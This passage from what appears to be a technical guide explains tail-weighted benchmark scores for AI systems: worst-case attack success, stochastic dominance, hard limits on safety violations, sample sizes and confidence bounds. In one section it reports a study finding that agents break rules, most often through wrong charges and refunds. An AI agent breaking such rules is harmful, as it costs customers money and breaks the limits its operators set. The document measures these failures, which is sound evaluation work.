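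When testers try several attacks on several tasks, they can take the worst attack overall or the worst attack on each task, just as they can with several wordings of a prompt. The table shows a made-up system that faces three attacks on five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 60% |
| Attack 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 60% |
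| Attack 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 80% |
| Worst attack on each task | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 20% |

The system's worst success rate is 60% under a single attack, but 20% if the opponent can choose a different attack for each task. The second figure can never be higher than the first. With $s_{i,m}$ for the result on task $i$ under attack $m$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_m s_{i,m}\;\le\;\min_m\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,m},$$

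because the lowest result on a task is at most the result under whichever single attack the opponent would have chosen. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the left-hand side as a measure of worst-case success, to report alongside the plain average over all disturbances. Pass^k applies the same calculation to repeated runs, with runs in place of attacks.

Which figure to use depends on the threat. The lower figure applies to an attacker who sees each task and can try every attack, and the higher one applies to a fault that affects all users at once, such as a broken tool.

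As with wordings, the lower figure falls quickly as the number of attacks grows, even if no single attack is very effective. Benchmarks that use this measure are comparable only if their attacks are similar in number and strength.

Rank weights again allow scores in between. Under linear weights, the system in the table scores 53% if the evaluator sorts the three results for each task and then averages over tasks, and 63% if the evaluator averages over tasks first and then sorts the attacks. The first score is again lower because an opponent who can rearrange the weights separately for each task has more freedom than one who must use the same arrangement for all tasks.

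## Can systems be compared without choosing weights?

Two evaluators may agree that bad results deserve extra weight but disagree about how much. They can still agree on which system is better if one scores higher under every weighting they would consider. To check this, they have to compare the systems' full sets of results.

### Performance profiles and first-order dominance

A system's performance profile plots the share of its outcomes above each threshold, so a higher curve is better. The profiles of A and B cross, since B's is higher at thresholds between 30 and 72 and A's is higher between 74 and 95.

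If one system's curve is never below another's, the first system has first-order dominance over the second. When both have the same number of outcomes, this means the first system's worst outcome is at least as good as the other's worst, its second worst is at least as good as the other's second worst, and so on. The first system therefore does at least as well on every rank-weighted score, including those that aren't tail-weighted, because each weight multiplies an outcome that is at least as good.

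A system can dominate another without winning on every task. System C has A's scores with the first and last tasks swapped, so it has the same profile as A. If C scored one point more on every task, it would dominate A even though it would score 64 points lower than A on the first task.

### Second-order dominance and its proof

An evaluator who has already decided to use a tail-weighted score can apply a less demanding test. Let $R_i$ be the total of a system's worst $i$ outcomes. Each outcome is the difference between two successive totals, so $R_i$ counts once with weight $w_i$ and once with $-w_{i+1}$. The earlier formula that builds a score from tail means therefore becomes, with $w_{n+1} = 0$ as before,

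$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,R_i.$$

Each coefficient is the drop from one weight to the next, which is never negative in a tail-weighted score. A system therefore can't have a lower score than another if its totals are never lower, a condition called second-order dominance.

The converse also holds. If a system's total is lower for some $i$, its mean over the worst $i$ outcomes is also lower, and that mean is itself a tail-weighted score. Second-order dominance therefore holds exactly when all tail-weighted scores agree on which system is better, apart from ties.

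| Worst outcomes included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's total | 30 | 118 | 208 | 300 | 395 |
| B's total | 72 | 146 | 222 | 300 | 380 |
| B's lead | 42 | 28 | 14 | 0 | −15 |

B has the higher total over the worst one, two or three outcomes, the systems tie over the worst four, and A is ahead over all five. Neither dominates, so their order depends on the weights. Under linear weights every coefficient is 1/15, and B leads by (42 + 28 + 14 + 0 − 15)/15 = 4.6 points. A leads only in the last column, where the coefficient is the weight on the best outcome, so A can't outscore B if a tail-weighted score gives that outcome no weight.

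Second-order dominance is much easier to achieve than first-order dominance. If B scored three points more on every task, its running totals would be 75, 152, 231, 312 and 395, so it would dominate A at second order despite scoring lower than A on four of the five tasks. B would need 15 points more on every task to dominate A at first order.

When systems have different numbers of outcomes, an evaluator can compare their tail means at every fraction instead. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) also give an equivalent test, which compares the areas under the systems' cumulative distributions to the left of each score. This area is the average shortfall below that score, which is the optimality gap when the score is the target. One system therefore dominates another at second order if its optimality gap is no larger at any target. They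 add that anyone averse to risk, meaning that each extra point matters less to them than the one before, will prefer the dominant system or be indifferent. Power means with an exponent of at most 1 therefore agree with second-order dominance too, if all scores are positive.

The mean minus the standard deviation, a common way to penalise uneven results, can fall when one result improves and none gets worse. A system that scores 50 on all four of its tasks gets 50. If it improves to 100 on one of them, its mean rises to 62.5, but its standard deviation rises from 0 to about 21.7, so its score falls to about 41.

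### How often do the curves cross?

Agarwal and colleagues report that first-order dominance is rare on reinforcement-learning benchmarks with many tasks, where profiles often cross several times. For example, the profiles of DreamerV2 and M-IQN, two of the stronger Atari algorithms they examined, cross repeatedly at scores below eight times the human level. They conclude that finer comparisons need summary scores.

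*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets and found first-order dominance in only two of the 28 pairs. The test was strict because one classifier had to dominate on three quality measures taken together. Using any one measure alone would have shown dominance in at least as many pairs.

Second-order dominance holds whenever first-order dominance does and in some other cases, but it is easy to rule out. If one system has the higher mean and the other has the higher minimum, neither dominates. On ComtradeBench, for example, GPT-5 had a slightly higher mean than Claude Haiku 4.5 but also had a run that scored zero.

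Small samples can also produce dominance by luck. If two equally good systems each have $n$ independent results with no ties, the chance that one is ahead at every rank is $2/(n+1)$, which is 18% for ten results each and 2% for a hundred. First-order dominance based on ten runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Some benchmarks use a different kind of profile because their tasks have no common scale. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), which has 47 engineering design tasks, plots the share of tasks on which a model's score is within a given factor of the best model's. GPT-5.4 was best on 24 tasks and within a factor of 1.1 of the best on 33, and the paper describes its performance as the most robust. But on eight tasks it finished alone in last place among the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on two, although its average between-system rank was almost the same (3.63 to GPT-5.4's 3.54).

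The factor of 1.1 is also less informative than it seems, because its meaning depends on the scale of each task's scores. Before taking ratios, *Frontier-Eng* shifts the scores on each task so that the worst model gets 1. If the scores on a task ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, the best model would get 1.08, so even the worst would be within a factor of 1.1 of it. If the task reported the same results as 80 to 88, the best model would get 9 and the worst would still get 1, far outside that factor.

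### Ranking systems when neither dominates

Researchers who still want to rank the systems can allow some crossing between their score distributions. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) proposed comparing neural networks by "almost" stochastic dominance, which tolerates a limited violation of strict dominance. *deep-significance* (2022), which describes software for such comparisons, calls the strict version "too strict to be practical".

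Nitsure and colleagues extended the idea to second-order dominance. Let $I_X(p)$ be the integral of system X's quantile function from 0 to $p$, the continuous version of a running total. The violation ratio for the claim that X dominates Y is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\bigl(0,\; I_Y(p)-I_X(p)\bigr)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 \bigl(I_Y(p)-I_X(p)\bigr)^2\,dp}.$$

It is 0% if X dominates Y and 100% if Y dominates X. With B as X and A as Y, it is about 3%, so B comes very close to second-order dominance over A. The first-order version, which uses the quantiles themselves, is 32%.

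A fixed limit on the violation ratio works for two systems, but it is hard to find one limit that orders many systems consistently. The paper's relative test instead averages each system's violation ratio over all its rivals, and the system with the lower average wins. The researchers test every pair of systems this way, estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data, and use a stricter significance level to allow for the number of pairs. They then use a Borda count to combine the pairwise wins.

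They applied this to 12 language models' answers to a test set of 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics scored each answer against a reference answer. They converted each score to a percentile among all the models' answers, then took the geometric mean of each answer's eight percentiles. The table gives the resulting ranks for six of the models. The last column uses ChatGPT's judgements of the answers in place of the eight metrics.

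| Model | Mean win rate | First-order test | Second-order test | Second-order test, ChatGPT's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Flan-T5 is sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues explain that the win rate measures how often a model wins, regardless of how bad its worst answers are. ChatGPT's judgements also put Flan-T5 near the bottom, which supports their warning about win rates. But Flan-T5 had already dropped to 11th under the first-order test, which puts no special emphasis on the tail, so most of its fall may come simply from accounting for the size of differences.

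The procedure also involves subjective choices, such as squaring the gaps. In the first-order comparison of A and B, B is ahead by 42 points at one place and A is ahead by 14, 14, 14 and 15 at the others. The squares add up to 1,764 for B and 813 for A, so B wins. The paper also describes an older definition of almost first-order dominance that doesn't square the gaps. Under that definition, the totals are 42 for B and 57 for A, so A wins. With two systems, the one with the higher mean always wins under the older definition.

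The order can also depend on which systems are compared, because the percentiles, the average over rivals and the Borda count all use the other models' results. The second-order test put the 12 models in the same order as a combination of several simpler scores, each the mean minus a measure of risk, so an evaluator could have used those scores directly.

In a second experiment, on toxic output from five models, the choice of text to score mattered more than which dominance test was used. Llama 2 70B came fourth under both tests when the researchers scored only the text that a model added to a toxic prompt, but first under both when they scored the prompt and the added text together.

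### Keeping severe failures out of the average

Another way to avoid choosing a weight for severe failures is to leave them out of the total and set a separate limit on them. Rabanser and colleagues do this in a study of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

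Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. A language model checked the records for broken rules. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Main findings |
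|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Outcomes still vary; agents choose similar actions but vary their order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models handle failures and format changes well; rewording still hurts many |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | The match has improved; separation has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA |
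| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

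The overall score is an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so it still involves weights. Predictability has only one measure, so that measure gets a third of the total, while getting the same outcome on repeated runs gets a ninth. Resistance to tool failures and resistance to format changes together get two-ninths, and most models are already near the maximum on both. A ceiling effect may therefore explain part of the slow progress, but it can't explain all of it, because outcome consistency is still low.

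Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because violations are rare but can be very serious. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of "hard constraints", which good results elsewhere can't offset.

Their safety score is itself an average, though. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks both score 0.99, so a limit on this score would treat them alike. An evaluator worried about catastrophes therefore needs a limit on high-severity violations alone. The paper reports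 violations by severity, which makes such a limit possible, but it doesn't set a numerical one. Its authors also plan to look for a principled way to include safety in the total.

Engineering benchmarks already enforce limits of this kind. In one *Frontier-Eng* task, an agent designs a fast-charging schedule for a battery, subject to limits on voltage, temperature and long-term damage. A schedule that breaks a limit gets no valid score, however fast it charges.

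A limit can also apply to a tail mean. *SHARP* (2026), a method for assessing social harms from language models, admits only models whose average risk score over the worst 5% of prompts stays below a set limit. It found several models with similar average risk but very different tail means. It uses the limit to exclude models or sort them into tiers, and deliberately doesn't rank them completely.

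### When someone has to choose one system

A natural objection is that a company that needs a customer-service agent has to pick one, and if the performance curves cross, dominance doesn't settle the choice.

The buyer can still use dominance to shorten the list. If one system dominates another at second order, no tail-weighted score ranks the dominated system higher, so a buyer who wants even results can usually drop the dominated system. This may not suit a buyer who cares mainly about particular tasks, because dominance ignores which task produced which score. A buyer who needs only the first task should prefer A to the improved version of C, even though the improved C dominates A.

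Next, the buyer can set a limit and choose the system with the best mean among those that meet it. If the mean of the worst two results has to be at least 60, A fails with 59 and the buyer chooses B. If the limit is 55, both pass and the buyer chooses A. Choosing the limit is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing weights, and a small change in the limit can change the outcome. The advantage of a limit is that people can discuss it in terms of results they would or wouldn't accept, and can set it before they see any scores.

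The right limit also depends on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

If the buyer doesn't want a limit, an evaluator can report the weights at which the systems change order. For A and B, the choice depends on whether the worst result deserves more than about a quarter of the weight. The buyer has to decide only that, rather than choose all five weights.

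A regulator often has an easier task, because it can decide which systems are acceptable without naming the best one. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. If no system meets the requirements, the regulator can reject them all, a decision that a ranking alone can't justify because some system always comes first.

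## How many tasks and runs does a tail-weighted score need?

If a regulator sets a limit on an agent's worst result, the agent is more likely to pass with five runs than with fifty, so the limit means little unless the regulator also fixes the number of runs. Tail-weighted scores that use more than the worst result depend less on the size of the test, but they still need more data than a plain average to reach the same precision.

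### More runs lower the minimum

Suppose a system's scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all $n$ runs score above $x$ is $(1-x)^n$, so the average minimum is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, that is 16.7 with five runs and 2.0 with fifty, so two identical systems would seem to differ by almost 15 points because one developer did ten times as many runs.

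The simplest remedy is to give every system the same number of runs. If that isn't possible, an evaluator can report the expected worst of $k$ draws, with the same $k$ for every system. This score averages the worst result over all sets of $k$ runs, so its expected value is the same with five runs or fifty, provided there are at least $k$. With $k = 5$, both systems would score 16.7 on average.

The mean of the worst fifth also depends on the number of runs, but much less. Its true value here is 10. With five runs, it is the worst run's score, which averages 16.7, and with fifty it averages 10.8. A small test makes the tail look too good because it rarely includes the most extreme results. This error shrinks as the test grows, whereas the minimum keeps falling towards the worst score the system can get.

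### Noise makes the worst group look worse

When an evaluator sorts averages instead of single runs, the error goes the other way. Suppose the accuracy of each group in a fixed set is estimated from a limited number of test items. The estimate for the truly worst group is correct on average, and the lowest estimate can't be higher than that one. The lowest estimate is therefore too low on average, unless the estimates are precise enough that noise never changes which group comes last.

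Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, with 100 test items per group. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 74%. If the evaluator divides the same 1,000 items into 40 groups, the lowest will average about 61.5%, even though the model's true accuracy is still 80% on every group.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in six measures of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. They simulated about 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups. Every measure overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. They propose correcting the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group estimates. With 50 people in each group and a true accuracy of 80% everywhere,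 noise alone produces a standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups, and the correction removes it on average.

The minimum has no such simple correction. One option is to find the worst group with half of the data and measure its accuracy with the other half, as Rutherford and colleagues did when they reran an agent's worst mazes. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen group, but that group may not actually be the worst. On average, the second measurement is therefore at or above the true minimum and the original one is at or below it, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true minimum.

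Another option is shrinkage, which pulls every group's estimate towards the overall result. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tested it on simulated drug trials in which the drug didn't work for one subgroup. The standard estimates ranked that subgroup worst in only 51% of simulations, and they made the worst-looking subgroup seem worse than it was by 0.29 on the study's logarithmic scale. One version of shrinkage ranked the correct subgroup worst in 63% of simulations and cut the error to 0.11. But it overstated the drug's effect in that subgroup by 0.09, while the standard estimate was correct on average. An evaluator who uses shrinkage to avoid false alarms therefore risks understating a real weakness.

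### Effective sample size

A rough way to compare the precision of different weights is to ask how many equally weighted outcomes would be as precise. If $n$ independent outcomes each have variance $\sigma^2$, a sum with fixed weights $w_i$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$. A plain mean of $m$ outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2},$$

which is the effective sample size.

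| Summary | With $n$ outcomes | With 50 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $n$ | 50 |
| Linear weights | About $3n/4$ | 38 |
| Interquartile mean | About $n/2$ | 25 |
| Mean of the worst $k$ | $k$ | 10 for the worst fifth |
| Geometric weights, ratio 1/2 | About 3 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, linear weights increase the standard error by only about 15% compared with the unweighted mean, while taking the mean of the worst fifth more than doubles it. With geometric weights at a fixed ratio, adding tasks barely reduces the standard error. The same formula explains why SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean is so fragile. One task carried a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score, which by itself limits the effective sample size to less than 9 of the 498 tasks.

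The formula is only a guide because it treats the weights as if the evaluator had assigned them before seeing the results. Rank weights go to sorted outcomes, which aren't independent and don't all vary by the same amount. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, give the variance of the largest of $n$ uniform draws, which by symmetry is also the variance of the smallest:

$$\frac{n}{(n+2)(n+1)^2}.$$

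For 50 draws on a scale from 0 to 100, the minimum has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 4.1 for the mean. The minimum is more stable despite its effective sample size of 1, because scores can't fall below zero and many come close to it.

The minimum is much less stable when scores have a long lower tail. Suppose a system's shortfalls from 100 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points, so larger shortfalls are rarer but have no fixed limit. The standard deviation is then 10 points for a single score, 1.4 for the mean of 50 scores, and 12.7 for the minimum of those 50. Robustness tests are often meant to find rare, severe failures, so the long-tailed case is usually more relevant.

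### When the best prompt is no better than chance

Developers often use a worst-group score to choose between versions of a system, and this choice adds another source of error. A prompt optimiser, for example, rewrites a language model's instructions, scores the versions on labelled examples and keeps the best one. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studies how much optimised prompts raise the accuracy of the worst group. The measured gain depends on two selections from noisy results, the best of many prompts and the worst of several groups.

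They tested Gemma 3 12B on three benchmarks. In CivilComments, the model judges whether a comment is toxic, and comments are grouped by the identity they mention. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are based on genre. In the third, it judges whether comments in six languages are toxic. On each benchmark, they compared a starting prompt with the optimisers' prompts and with eleven edits that changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

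To find out how much the best prompt would gain by chance, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times and recalculated every prompt's gain. They subtracted each prompt's actual gain from its recalculated ones, which leaves only the noise, and recorded the largest remainder in each resample. The average of these largest remainders is the gain to expect from the best prompt if none is truly better than the original.

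| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Largest worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain expected by chance (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of so large a gain by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| How often the worst group stays the worst when resampled | 47% | 91% | 93% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 would be expected to gain by chance. Yet 31 of the prompts significantly changed accuracy on whichever label the model handled worse; 14 raised it and 17 lowered it. The prompts mostly reduced missed toxic comments while increasing false alarms, or the reverse, and none significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test.

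The worst group on CivilComments is also hard to identify. The same group scored worst in fewer than half of the resamples, although every group had the same number of test examples. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this instability makes the observed minimum 1.3 points too low, compared with about 0.1 on the other two benchmarks.

#### A real gain that the minimum missed

In the six-language test, one optimised prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. This 6.1-point gain was significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. But accuracy in German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, making German the new worst language. The worst-language score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which wasn't significant.

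At almost the same rate of false alarms, the new prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments and the best strictness edit caught 76%, so the Amharic gain wasn't just a result of flagging more comments.

The gain in the minimum can never exceed the gain for the group that was worst at the start, since the new minimum is at most that group's new score. A developer who wants to help Amharic speakers needs the 6.1-point gain in Amharic, while one who promises a minimum standard in every language needs the 2.4-point gain in the minimum. A milder tail weighting, such as the mean of the worst two languages, doesn't recover the gain in Amharic. That mean rises by only about 1.5 points because it also counts the drop in German.

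#### More groups, fewer detectable gains

On MultiNLI, Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the same examples and answers into different numbers of groups. Of the 22 optimised prompts, 17 had significant gains when the whole test was one group, but none did with ten groups. The average size of the differences stayed the same, but the confidence intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups because each group had less data.

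With the ten real genres, two gains were still significant. One genre was the worst under every prompt, so the minimum always came from the same group, which probably helped. The result is a reason for caution about small groups, but it doesn't mean the 17 overall gains were false.

They also checked whether a difference between two prompts on one half of the test had the same sign on the other half, counting only differences whose confidence interval excluded zero. On CivilComments, the sign was the same for 60% of differences in the minimum, 69% of differences in the mean of the worst quarter of groups, and 89% of differences in the mean of all groups. For a soft minimum, which gives lower-scoring groups more weight without ignoring the rest, it was the same for 87–89%.

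Marchenko and Somov found that on CivilComments, smoothed versions of the minimum ranked the prompts almost exactly as the mean did (a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99). They were more stable than the minimum largely because they were closer to measuring average performance. On MultiNLI, the mean of the worst quarter was both stable and close to the minimum, because changing the prompt moved the scores for all genres in the same direction. An evaluator who uses a milder tail weighting should therefore check how its ranking differs from the mean's. If the two rankings agree, the extra weight on the tail adds little for those systems.

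#### Gains that disappeared on other models

Four optimised prompts, two on MultiNLI and two in Amharic, significantly helped Gemma on the group that started worst. Marchenko and Somov then tried the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the original prompt. None of the gains appeared, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Chance selection could explain a gain that shrinks to zero on a second model but not a significant loss, so the prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular errors. A larger test set for Gemma alone wouldn't have revealed this.

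The paper recommends seven checks on a reported worst-group gain. Only the last one needs new answers from a model.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Calculate accuracy without groups | The prompts change the model's strictness but not its overall accuracy |
| Repeat the comparison with random groups | The result doesn't depend on the real groups |
| Compare the best gain with the gain expected by chance | The winner was lucky |
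| Resample to see whether the worst group changes | The minimum compares different groups |
| Report the number of groups and the interval width | The groups are too small to detect a gain |
| Report the gain for the group that was worst at the start | The minimum hides an improvement |
| Try the prompt on another model | The gain belongs to one model |

Marchenko and Somov also registered 18 predictions before collecting the data for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. They cite this as a reason to run the checks instead of relying on experience. Their evidence comes from three yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of each label, so the size of these effects may differ on other tasks.

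### Why the bootstrap fails at the minimum

Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for a complicated summary. An evaluator draws $n$ outcomes from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval.

This works badly for the minimum, because no resample can contain a result worse than the worst one observed. Each resample includes that result with probability

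$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches 63% as $n$ grows. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this calculation, for the maximum, to prove that the method fails however large the sample is. For system A's five scores, 67% of resamples have a minimum of exactly 30 and none has a lower one. The interval can't allow for a sixth task on which A might score 10.

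Dalitz and Lögler describe a workaround that draws fewer than $n$ outcomes each time and rescales the results. It works under weaker conditions, but the evaluator has to know the rate at which the summary's error shrinks as data accumulate and has to choose the size of the smaller samples. In their simulations, this size affected how often the interval contained the true value, and an automatic estimate of the rate could be badly wrong. The ordinary bootstrap was better for the mean. It is also a reasonable choice for linear weights or for a tail mean that covers many outcomes, since neither depends on a single result.

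The bootstrap has a different problem with noisy group averages. The observed averages already contain noise, and resampling the test items adds more. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value only 10–15% of the time when the groups really differed, and never when they were equal. For groups that differed, subtracting the noise once raised this rate to 60–68%, and subtracting it twice, once for the data and once for the resampling, raised it to 93–95%.

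Correcting the intervals can change the conclusion. In a test of a classifier that predicts incomes from US census data, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in the share of high earners it identified, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Bounds that hold for any distribution

Some bounds require no resampling and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The simplest applies to quantiles. The worst of $n$ independent runs scores above the quantile at $a$ only if every run does, which has a probability of at most $(1-a)^n$. For ten runs, this bound is 5% when $a$ is about 26%. So if the worst of ten runs scores 60, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the quantile at 26% is at least 60. Ten runs don't support any such claim about the worst 5% or 10%.

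For tail means, an evaluator can start from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution may be from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of outcomes at or below any score differs from the true share by no more than

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) turns this into bounds for tail means and other tail-weighted scores. To get a lower bound, the evaluator replaces the best fraction $c$ of outcomes with the lowest possible outcome and recalculates the tail-weighted score. No distribution within the allowed distance can have a lower score.

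The method is general but needs a lot of data. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, $c$ is 13.6%, so the worst tenth of the altered results consists entirely of zeros and the bound is zero. The bound can exceed zero only with at least 185 runs. With 1,000 runs, $c$ is 4.3%. If the worst tenth of those runs all scored 50, the guaranteed tail mean would be only about 28.5.

Snell and colleagues designed tighter bounds for the tail by using the fact that the most extreme sorted outcomes vary less in their position in the true distribution than the middle ones do. They tested the bounds on a program that detects objects in photographs. For the mean loss, the best upper bound was 0.055 and the actual value was 0.048. For the tail mean, their best upper bound was 0.419 and the actual value was 0.207. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound for the tail mean was 1.0, the largest loss possible. Part of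 the gap comes from a correction for choosing among many settings of the program, but the bound for the mean included the same correction and was still close to the actual value.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

All these bounds assume independent outcomes. Twenty runs of one task aren't independent evidence about how a system handles other tasks, so an evaluator has to keep the two kinds of variation apart. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula for an average success rate over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

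$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{N}\right).$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the tasks' true success rates and $v$ is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

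To estimate how a system would score if the same benchmark were run again, an evaluator keeps the tasks fixed and resamples the runs within each one. To estimate how it would score on other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator resamples whole tasks, each with all its runs. Resampling the runs as well would count the noise between runs twice, much as in Lum and colleagues' intervals. No resampling method corrects for a benchmark whose makers deliberately chose hard tasks.

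For an average, it is usually best to spend a fixed budget on more tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the true success rates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so $\tau^2 = 1/12$ and $v = 1/6$. With 400 runs in total, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 |

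A tail-weighted score over tasks can't use the last design, because a task run once scores either 0 or 100, and the evaluator can't tell a hard task from an unlucky run. Even with 20 runs per task, noise lowers the score considerably. If a system's true success rate is 80% on every task, the worst fifth of a large set of tasks will average about 67% after 20 runs each and about 74% after 100. Rerunning only the tasks that look worst, as in Rutherford and colleagues' maze test, takes fewer runs than running every task 100 times.

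### How many runs does it take to see a rare failure?

As in random adversarial search, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the failure rate. To make this chance at least 95%, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 runs. Five runs would reveal the failure only 23% of the time, and ten runs 40% of the time. A failure rate of 1% requires 299 runs, and 0.1% requires nearly 3,000. The required number of runs is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

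If 59 runs produce no failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual standard error is zero when no run fails, but that this doesn't prove the system never fails.

Seeing a failure takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it happens. If a system fails on 5% of runs, an evaluator needs 124 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three failures, but roughly 460 to estimate the failure rate to within about 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that system and one that fails 10% of the time, the evaluator needs about 430 runs of each.

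A small pilot test is a poor basis for reducing these numbers. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that on two of eight simulated-robot tasks, confidence intervals from three training runs were narrower than those from twenty, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

The calculation also depends on whether the 5% refers to runs or tasks. If a system fails in 5% of its runs on every task, 59 runs of a single task are enough. But if it always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the others, repeating a task adds no information, and the evaluator needs 59 different tasks. A benchmark with 20 randomly chosen tasks and three runs of each has 60 runs, but only a 64% chance of including a task on which the system fails.

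## How can a tail-weighted score be gamed or misread?

Under a tail-weighted score, a developer gains most by working on a system's weakest task. If A's developers raise its score on the fifth task from 30 to 88, its mean rises by 11.6 points, but its score under linear weights rises by 19.3. The gain is the same whether the developers fixed the weakness, which benefits users, or only trained A on the test questions for that task.

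### Training on the benchmark's tasks

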